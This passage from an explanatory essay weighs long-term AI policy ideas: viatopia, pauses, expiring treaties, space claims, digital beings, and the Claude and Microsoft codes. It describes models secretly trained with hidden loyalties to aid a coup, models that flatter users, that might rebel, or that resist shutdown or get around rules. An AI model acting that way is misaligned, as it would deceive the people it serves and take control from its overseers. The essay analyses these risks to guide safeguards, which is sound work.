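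Ord calls this a straw man, saying that neither he nor MacAskill ever proposed banning all new technology until the reflection was complete. They would hold back only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, until people had found a safe way to take them or had shown that the risk was unavoidable. The essay *For A Deep Reflection* likewise accepts that nobody could freeze progress for 1,000 years, but still objects to private actors transforming the universe through unplanned decisions.

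This deals with Hanson's picture of a frozen society but not with his point about small changes. In gradual disempowerment, for example, people would lose control through ordinary business decisions, and a ban on a few radical technologies might not prevent that. Even a narrow ban would be hard to maintain for as long as Ord would like. If it had a 5% chance of collapsing each century, it would have about a 60% chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a 1% chance of lasting 10,000.

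### Can a society become safe without making the big decisions?

A society needs to be safe before it can take its time over its biggest decisions, but it may have to make some of them to become safe. *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits this objection to Felix Stocker and Hanson. *Mapping Positive Visions* gives decisions about global government, settling space, enhancing human minds and using AI as examples. Countries might need a powerful global authority to stop every laboratory in the world from building superintelligence, for instance, but people would want to think for a long time about whether to have one.

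The forum's entry suggests that dividing the future into first becoming safe and then reflecting may be a mistake. Ord now also calls this order a simplification. Governments could use temporary measures, such as a treaty they have to renew every ten years, and keep debating in the meantime. That would leave later generations more freedom than a permanent world government would, but the treaty might lapse when it is most needed. Every arrangement involves this trade-off, so a society has to decide how much safety to give up to keep its options open.

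### Should the priority be delay?

Tristan Katz, another reader of the viatopia essay, thought it was a mistake to offer a positive vision of the transition to superintelligence. He argued that if the transition is as dangerous as MacAskill believes, the priority is to delay it until people can make it safe. He compared the essay to describing a good nuclear future just before the invention of the bomb, without saying that waiting would be best. He wanted any such vision to carry an explicit disclaimer.

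Jonas Hallgren replied that delay may be impossible, and that people find it easier to act on a positive goal than on a prohibition. In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill said that avoiding lock-in could matter more than getting the benefits of AI quickly, so he does not oppose delay.

Katz is right that nobody needs a theory of viatopia to ask for a delay. But a temporary delay has to end, and Dai asks supporters of a pause, "Pause until when, and for what purpose?" A commenter answered that the purpose is to gain time, and that supporters deliberately leave the long-term solution open because they disagree about it. Leaving it open is a sensible way to build a coalition, but once the pause begins, its supporters will have to agree on what must be in place before development restarts. A list like MacAskill's would give them somewhere to start.

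### Does viatopia guide choices?

Nearly everyone already favours much of what MacAskill groups under the new name "viatopia", such as wealth, science and peace. But he claims that viatopia leads to "substantively different recommendations", and in some cases it does. A convinced utilitarian might want to build a superintelligence that maximises happiness and let it run the world. Someone who cares only about preventing extinction might support a single world power. A viatopian would resist both plans, because each gives one set of values or one group permanent control.

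The idea of viatopia is much less helpful when two items on the list conflict. The world government in MacAskill and Assadi's example would prevent extinction but lock in authoritarian control. A viatopia is supposed to have both a low risk of catastrophe and open options, but the idea includes no rule for how much of one to give up for the other. If the risk of extinction were high enough, the government's supporters could claim with some justification to be building a viatopia.

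MacAskill promised that later essays would describe viatopia more concretely, and they might have included some weights for its conditions. Forethought's page *William MacAskill*, which lists his articles up to late April 2026, includes pieces on world government and international AI projects but no sequel to the viatopia essay. In his interview, he answers Mathers's question about power and part of Katz's objection, but he doesn't say how to rank the conditions or why people should trust their judgement of them.

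Viatopia is most useful for judging permanent choices that look safe and popular. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* raised the idea of tying the future to humanity's values in 2026 so that no dangerous ideology could take over later, but recognised that earlier civilisations could have used the same rule to make wives obey their husbands for ever. Training every AI system to uphold the values of 2026 might end many present arguments without raising the risk of extinction. A viatopian could still oppose it without knowing which of those values are wrong.

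## What would a long-term vision require of AI developers and governments?

Developers are already choosing which values to train into AI systems, and governments are choosing how closely to supervise them. A long-term vision may help both reject a bad permanent choice, but they also need to know what to do instead. The fullest list of suggestions is in MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025). He proposes about a dozen measures and warns that many may prove misguided, or even harmful, on closer study.

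A long-term vision adds whichever of these measures a government concerned only with present problems would not want anyway. MacAskill expects most people to care much more about avoiding a catastrophe soon than about how good the distant future is. If he is right, measures that help with present problems already have supporters, and extra effort might achieve more on the others. But people may have neglected some of those because nobody can make much progress on them yet.

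### Measures with an immediate benefit

The minister would already want to prevent pandemics and nuclear war. MacAskill's further reason is that a catastrophe could destroy existing democracies even if most people survived it, and he expects the survivors to be less trusting, less cooperative and less open to new moral ideas.

She might also want better ways of voting. Suppose 60% of voters want stricter rules on AI but split equally between two candidates who promise them. A third candidate who opposes the rules can then win with 40%. Under approval voting, people can vote for every candidate they find acceptable, so one of the first two could win with 60%. MacAskill also likes sortition, choosing citizens by lot to study a question and decide it. He notes that hardly any major institution has adopted such methods, because changing how people vote also changes who has power. They may be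 easier to adopt in new institutions, where no one has yet won office under the old rules.

AI could also help people make decisions. MacAskill suggests AI tools for checking facts, making forecasts, advising politicians and helping countries negotiate. He would like an independent agency to rate models on whether they answer accurately, argue well, detect when they are making things up, and avoid statements that are true but misleading. The minister would have good reason to fund this now, since it could reduce misinformation and improve her department's work.

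MacAskill thinks society is more likely to rely on AI advice too little than too much. Governments may be slow to buy the best systems, or too busy to learn which ones they can trust. That seems plausible for governments, but less so for everyone else, given how readily current models flatter their users. A rating agency would help prevent both mistakes, as long as developers didn't train their models just to pass its tests.

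The minister would probably not pay for one of his other ideas, that donors should buy large amounts of AI research on humanity's long-term choices as soon as AI can do it well. Companies have little reason to fund this research, and it would be most useful in the short period while those choices were still open.

### Keeping anyone from seizing power

MacAskill describes three ways in which AI could help a small group take over a country. A leader could use AI systems that obey him personally and ignore the law. Someone could secretly train a system to be loyal to them, and nobody else would find out until the coup. Or a few insiders could keep the best AI for strategy, hacking and weapons design to themselves.

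Developers could make a coup harder by training their AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with one, and by testing the systems for hidden loyalties. They could also limit what their own senior executives can do with the systems. Governments could require more openness from developers, give several branches of government a role in oversight, and buy military AI from more than one company.

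Using several suppliers raises the chance that at least one system is compromised. If each supplier has an independent 5% chance of selling a system with a secret loyalty, an army with three suppliers has a 14% chance of getting at least one compromised system, but only about a one in 8,000 chance that all three are compromised. The army is therefore safer if a coup would need all three systems, but less safe if one would be enough. It would have to make sure that no single system could act without the others.

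The minister would want most of this, because coups and corrupt leaders are already a problem, but she might not share MacAskill's worry about a democracy becoming too powerful. He thinks even a democracy that dominated the world could become a dictatorship once it no longer needed its people's work or military service. He therefore wants superintelligence to come from a group of countries, or from one country in which many organisations share power. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan already have some bargaining power because they provide essential parts of the chip supply chain. MacAskill suggests that America's democratic allies build more data centres and advanced chip factories. This would spread power more widely, but he acknowledges that it could also intensify the race to build superintelligence.

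Forethought's essay also contains an argument for concentrating decisions. Suppose the future depends on five decisions and is worth nothing unless all five are right. If five people each make one decision, with an 80% chance of being right, all five are right only 33% of the time. A single leader who gets all five right 60% of the time, and all five wrong otherwise, would do better. But if each right decision adds a fifth of the possible value, the five people achieve 80% of that value on average and the leader 60%.

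MacAskill does not recommend such a leader. He warns that people who gather power for good purposes may use it less nobly than they expect and may be poor judges of who is responsible. He thinks people usually do better by working for things that others also want. These are good reasons, and they count against a company that wants to build superintelligence first because it trusts itself more than its rivals.

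### Agreements that expire

To keep choices open, MacAskill wants major new laws and institutions to expire after a set period, such as 20 years, unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson similarly thought every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, writing to James Madison that "the earth belongs always to the living generation".

For example, Intelsat, an international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began with interim agreements. After five years, its members started to negotiate permanent ones, which took effect four years later. Countries other than the United States were more willing to join because the first terms were temporary.

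Twenty years could be too long if technology changes very quickly. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after AI systems had done a certain amount of computing. The review would then come sooner if AI sped up, but governments would need a reliable way to measure how much computing everyone had done.

The balance of power may also change before the agreement expires. If 20 countries signed a treaty on superintelligence and one of them then became a thousand times richer than the rest, it could refuse to renew the treaty except on its own terms. So although an expiry date protects later generations from a bad agreement, it could also let the strongest country leave a good one. Countries could reduce this risk by keeping the old terms in force until they agreed on new ones, but a country that liked the old terms could then block any change.

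The minister already has some reason to want expiry dates, since they let her drop policies that fail. She would have less reason to insist on one for a popular policy that was working.

### Claims to resources in space

The minister and MacAskill differ most on space. She cares about satellites because people use them for communication and weather forecasts, while he cares about who will own the rest of the solar system and, eventually, other stars.

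The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. A country or company that captured much of it could outgrow all its rivals without fighting them. A billionfold increase is about 30 doublings, so a country that doubled its energy use every year could keep growing for three decades after its rivals had reached the limit of what Earth can supply. There is far more energy beyond the solar system, and an early claim there could last a very long time.

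MacAskill suggests that governments ban some large claims, or require international approval for them. Because few governments would accept strict limits now, he also suggests rules that take effect later, for instance when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. But this might leave little time to negotiate. If the space economy then doubled every six months and Earth's stayed the same size, it would catch up in a little over three years. Intelsat's members needed four years to agree on permanent terms for satellites. Governments would therefore have to negotiate most of the details in advance, so that reaching the threshold only brings the rules into force.

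Small changes to present agreements might be easier. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 refers to "the Moon and other celestial bodies", although those other bodies contain vastly more resources than the Moon. The treaty is also unclear about which private uses of those resources would violate it, and the United States is very permissive about extracting them. MacAskill thinks a new law or treaty could include a clause requiring international agreement for any claim outside the solar system. Few people would object, because few expect anyone to make such a claim soon.

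That lack of interest may make a treaty clause easy to pass, but a government that later stood to lose a lot from it could withdraw from the treaty. The clause would still give other countries something to appeal to, which seems better than leaving everything to whoever arrives first. MacAskill doesn't claim to know how people should divide the resources. He asks, for example, whether future generations should get a share, whether some star systems should be nature reserves, and what an owner may do to the beings living there.

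### Policy on digital beings

MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he has "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like, and that nobody else has worked it out either. But he expects governments to make some of the decisions about it soon. Corporations can already own property and sign contracts, and businesses may want AI agents to have similar powers. He doubts that AI systems will ask for rights, because companies profit from owning them and will probably train them not to.

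Anthropic has taken small steps to limit abuse of its models. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) reports that since 12 November its usage policy has forbidden "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards Claude. The rule covers only extreme cases, so users may still swear at Claude in frustration, write dark fiction with it or test it for research. Anthropic enforces the rule by letting Claude end the conversation, which some models have been able to do since August 2025. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 how likely it was to be conscious, it gave figures of 15–20%. Kyle Fish, an Anthropic researcher, had estimated 15% for AI in 2025. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft and Pope Leo XIV both reject the idea that AI could be conscious.

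Nobody knows how to check these figures. But even a small chance that a model can suffer seems to justify letting it leave an abusive conversation, because this costs almost nothing. Paying AI systems for their work would cost far more. MacAskill thinks pay and good treatment could reduce their reasons to rebel, and would slow AI development by making AI labour more expensive. But he warns that giving AI systems too many rights too early could make it harder for people to stay in control.

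He suggests temporary laws here, since people know so little about the subject. Some rights would be much easier to withdraw than others. A government could end a trial of AI wages after five years, but if it gave digital beings the vote and they became a majority, they could vote to keep it. So it would be safer to begin with protection from cruelty and perhaps some economic rights, and to delay voting rights until people understand much more.

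The minister has no obvious reason to do any of this, unless she comes to believe that AI systems are already suffering.

### What Anthropic wants Claude to value

Most of these measures would need new laws, but a developer can decide on its own what its models should value. Anthropic trains Claude on a long document it calls a constitution. The version it published in January 2026 is mainly the work of Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, two philosophers at the company.

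*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, is mostly meant to give Claude good judgement rather than a long list of rules. It sets Claude's priorities in order: supporting human oversight, being ethical, following Anthropic's more detailed guidelines, and being helpful. It also sets a few absolute limits, such as never giving serious help with weapons that could kill huge numbers of people.

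One of those limits covers attempts to seize "unprecedented and illegitimate" control over a society, its economy or its army. Such attempts used to need soldiers, officials and ordinary citizens, any of whom could refuse. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help, even if Anthropic asks. They want it to judge whether a use of power is legitimate by considering whether the process is fair, whether courts or voters can hold the powerful to account, and whether anything important is secret. If Claude becomes persuaded that helping one group gain outsized power would be good, it should suspect that someone has manipulated it.

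Both this and their view of the future are close to MacAskill's first measure. They would be "reasonably optimistic" about a world with very advanced technology if it kept roughly today's diversity and balance of power. They prefer this to a more centralised world, even one built on values that sound attractive now, partly because they don't know what is best in the long run. They write that humanity doesn't have to get everything right but must avoid mistakes it can't recover from. This is probably the clearest statement of a long-term aim in anything developers have published about how their models should behave.

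Claude's developers want people to be able to correct it for a similar reason. Suppose that making a model with good values correctable does 1 unit of harm, because people sometimes overrule it when it is right. Suppose also that a model with bad values does 100 units of harm if nobody can correct it, and none if people can, because they always catch it. Making the model correctable is then worthwhile if the chance of bad values is above about 1%. Developers cannot rule out a 1% chance, so the case for oversight is strong.

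The calculation assumes that the people correcting the model mean well. Askell and Carlsmith recognise that a completely obedient model would be dangerous if the wrong people controlled it, so they let Claude refuse to take part in something abhorrent, as long as it doesn't lie, sabotage the work or resist being shut down. But Anthropic's official processes still have final authority over oversight, and Anthropic writes the constitution. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, considers it obviously too early to make the document hard to amend, because nobody has answered its questions well yet. He is right, but a document that Anthropic can easily change is weak protection against Anthropic. If its leaders wanted help seizing power, they could try to train a new model that wouldn't refuse. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general models, and the company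 says some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

### Whose ethics should a model learn?

MacAskill wants developers to build AI that does more than obey. He thinks an AI adviser should push back on selfish or foolish requests, as a good presidential adviser would. If people lost control of AI, an AI that cared about them might leave them a flourishing society on Earth and do something worthwhile with the rest of space.

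He thinks AI should ideally be unsure what is good and want to do whatever turns out to be good. An AI with slightly mistaken moral beliefs would probably try to preserve them, whereas one with a slightly mistaken way of reasoning might notice and correct its errors. He predicted in August 2025 that companies would not build such AI, because they would want predictable models that avoid controversy.

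Five months later, Anthropic published a constitution that comes quite close to what he wanted. Askell and Carlsmith treat ethics as unsolved, like an open problem in physics or mathematics. If there is a true ethics that applies to everyone, they hope Claude will follow it. If there isn't, they hope it will follow whatever humanity's moral traditions would agree on after developing in ways that people endorse. If there is no such agreement, they fall back on the constitution's own ideals of honesty, avoiding harm and caring about everyone affected. These are Anthropic's intentions, though, and it says Claude may not always live up to them.

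Sibarium (2026), in *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’*, criticised this approach in the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site. He points out that several senior Anthropic employees, including Carlsmith, don't believe in objective moral truths, even though the constitution tells Claude to imagine what a thoughtful senior employee would do in a difficult case. This is less damaging than it sounds, because people who doubt that morality is objective can still care deeply about others, and the constitution allows that morality may or may not be objective. A better objection is that a few employees of one company are choosing the moral outlook of a system that talks to millions of people. That objection would apply equally if they all believed in objective morality.

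Microsoft puts more weight on human control. It published a draft code of conduct for its own models on 14 September 2026, which Suleyman described to Reuters as a constitution of sorts (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). The draft is 37 pages long and should guide model development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). According to the trade magazine THE Journal, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* places human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept being shut down, and they must fail at a task rather than get around the rules to complete it. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

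This would help to prevent an AI takeover. The minister would like it too, since an agent that ignores its limits can already delete files or leak data. But human control is not enough for a good long-term future, because a dictator could have perfect control over an AI. It also matters which people are in control and whether anyone can remove them.

### Should AI help people flourish?

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include researchers from Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue in *Positive Alignment* that developers have concentrated too much on preventing harm. They compare AI safety to psychology, which for most of the twentieth century studied mental illness much more than living well. A model can obey every safety rule and still flatter its users or make them dependent on it.

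Laukkonen and colleagues want AI to be safe and to support human and ecological flourishing. For example, a model that writes a student's essay for her does nothing dangerous, but she learns nothing from it. The researchers would consider the model more successful if it helped her finish the essay and made her better able to write the next one alone. They suggest following users for long periods to see whether the users become more skilled, less lonely and more independent.

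The obvious objection is that an AI company should not decide what is good for people. Sibarium quotes Nina Panickssery, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who thinks AI companies should help users do "whatever they'd want" instead of imposing supposedly objective values. Laukkonen and colleagues take the danger of paternalism seriously, and answer that people should choose whether to get guidance and what kind.

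For example, a man who gambles too much might tell his AI in January to stop him placing bets, then ask it to place one in March. If it refuses, it is following his own considered wish rather than its own judgment that gambling is bad. But he may have changed his mind for good reasons, so he must have a way to cancel the instruction. He could agree in advance that any cancellation takes effect a day later, which would give him time to think without taking the decision away from him.

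People who keep an AI system's default settings have given only weak consent to the idea of a good life behind them. Laukkonen and colleagues cite an estimate that more than a billion people use AI systems each month. If 95% of them kept the defaults, the developers' idea of a good life would guide more than 950 million people who had never asked for it. Developers can't really avoid this by leaving out all such ideas, because a model that gives people whatever they ask for also affects how they live. They can at least make the default settings visible, easy to change and fairly modest.

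The objection that a refusal is paternalistic also fails when the harm falls on someone else. Laukkonen and colleagues observe that hardly anyone minds when a model refuses to help build a bomb, but that the same model may help someone run a factory farm more efficiently. Refusing to help the farmer would not be paternalistic, because it would not be for the farmer's own good. But people disagree about whether the farm is wrong, and a developer would be taking a side whether its model helped or refused.

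Laukkonen and colleagues propose that many communities and institutions shape AI systems, so that no single organisation chooses everyone's values. They contrast this with China, where the law requires generative AI to conform to the Communist Party's "core socialist values". Developers have made a few attempts to consult the public. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 people, chosen to be representative, to help write principles for a model. The model trained on those principles was less biased than before on several measures and performed just as well on standard tests. OpenAI consulted a similar number of people around the world and changed some of its rules, but turned down other requests because it thought they were too risky.

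Consultation gives the public more influence, but the companies still make the final decision, and people living today are likely to share some moral mistakes. Local control could protect those mistakes. For example, a community that didn't want girls to study could adapt its AI to discourage them. Laukkonen and colleagues also expect most of the experiments to use models whose weights anyone can download, which would spread power but make dangerous models impossible to recall.

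The minister would probably support much of this, because loneliness, poor education and dependence on chatbots are present problems. This would contribute to the long-term future mainly by preserving several views of a good life, provided that people could still leave a community or argue with it.

### What companies and governments have agreed to do

Many of AI companies' commitments are about preventing disasters. Anthropic (2023) created its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks and has revised it many times since. Three new versions took effect in the ten weeks to 8 July 2026. Frequent revision lets a company learn from experience, but outsiders can't rely much on a promise that the company can rewrite by itself.

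In a voluntary accord signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. The auditors could help prevent both accidents and seizures of power, for instance if the standards required them to look for hidden loyalties and check who can change a model's training. Their value will depend on how much the companies let them see and what happens when they find a problem.

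The European Union's AI Act is binding, and much of it deals with present harms. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned apps that make fake nude images of real people. But the July amendment that added this ban also postponed the duties on high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, to December 2027 and August 2028. The minister would welcome the ban and probably regret the delay. On the AI Futures Project's timeline, AI could outperform the best human researchers before most of the postponed duties apply.

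The accord's deadlines and the EU's amendment could make AI systems safer and better behaved, which would help with almost any long-term aim. But they do not help settle who may claim resources in space or what people owe digital beings.

### Slowing AI development

More time would help with nearly every measure on MacAskill's list, since governments could use it to finish treaties and people could use it to think. To gain time, he suggests measures such as requiring safety tests for any AI that does AI research, keeping people involved in the main research decisions, and limiting how many chips or power stations countries build each year. During a period of very fast progress, governments could also stop companies from pooling their chips. He estimates that pooling would roughly triple the computing power available for the largest training runs.

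Each country has a reason to cheat on an agreement to develop AI slowly. Suppose two countries each gain 3 points a year if both go slowly and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. In a single year, racing is better whatever the other country does. But if the rivalry continues, a country that cheats gains 1 extra point in the first year and then gets 2 fewer points every year afterwards, because the other country starts racing too. Keeping the agreement is better if the rivalry has more than a one in three chance of continuing each year.

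MacAskill is hopeful partly for this reason. He expects each country's spies to notice quickly if the other speeds up. He also expects political leaders to dislike an economy that doubles every six months, since people already at the top have the most to lose from upheaval.

But superintelligence could end the rivalry. If a country that cheated could win permanently, and winning were worth 30 points, it would do better by keeping the agreement only if the rivalry had more than a 90% chance of continuing each year. An agreement is therefore most likely to last if countries make it before either is close to a decisive lead.

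Anthropic has begun to slow down unilaterally. Amodei announced in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 30 November 2026, that the company had delayed training its next large model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, though smaller research projects continue. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse, and it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve AI capabilities.

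Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay in training would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or about one day for every 17 days of delay. This is presumably in part because much of the research continues in the meantime, at Anthropic and elsewhere. Two or three days is far too short for a society to consider what kind of future it wants, and much shorter than most of the nonzero delays that are optimal in Bostrom's models. The decision may still matter if it makes the next model safer or encourages other companies to join a longer delay.

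The minister would find a longer delay hard to judge. It would give workers and schools more time to adapt, but some of her patients would die waiting for cures. She might accept it to reduce the risk of a catastrophe, but probably not just to give people time to decide about space and digital beings.

### The measures compared

The table shows how far the minister's aims would support each measure, and where each one stood in early December 2026.

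| Measure | Purpose | Overlap with present problems | Current status | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing pandemics and nuclear war | Save lives and protect democracy | Almost complete | Already a widely shared aim | A long-term vision adds little to the case |
| Better voting and AI advice | Help people make wiser decisions | Large | Few major institutions use the new voting methods | Those in power may resist, and AI may mislead |
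| Rules against seizing power | Stop a small group from ruling through AI | Large | Anthropic trains Claude to refuse | A developer can change its own rules |
| Human control of AI | Let people correct or stop a harmful system | Large | In Claude's constitution and Microsoft's draft code | The people in control may be the danger |
| Positive alignment | Help people live well by their own standards | Large | Mostly a research proposal | Most people may never change the settings |
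| Outside audits | Find dangerous faults in companies' systems and controls | Moderate | Voluntary, with a deadline of 31 December | Auditors may see too little |
| EU duties on high-risk AI | Protect people from harmful uses of AI | Almost complete | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 | AI may change greatly before they apply |
| Slowing AI development | Gain time for safety and for large decisions | Mixed, because cures would come later | Anthropic has delayed training by at least six weeks | Rivals may continue |
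| Agreements that expire | Let later generations choose again | Moderate | Intelsat is an early example | A stronger country may refuse to renew |
| Limits on claims in space | Stop the first arrivals from keeping nearly everything | Very small | The Outer Space Treaty leaves private use unclear | Countries may withdraw once the limits matter |
| Policy on digital beings | Avoid mistreating them or giving them power too soon | Small, unless AI can already suffer | Anthropic bans extreme cruelty to Claude | Nobody can tell which systems have feelings |
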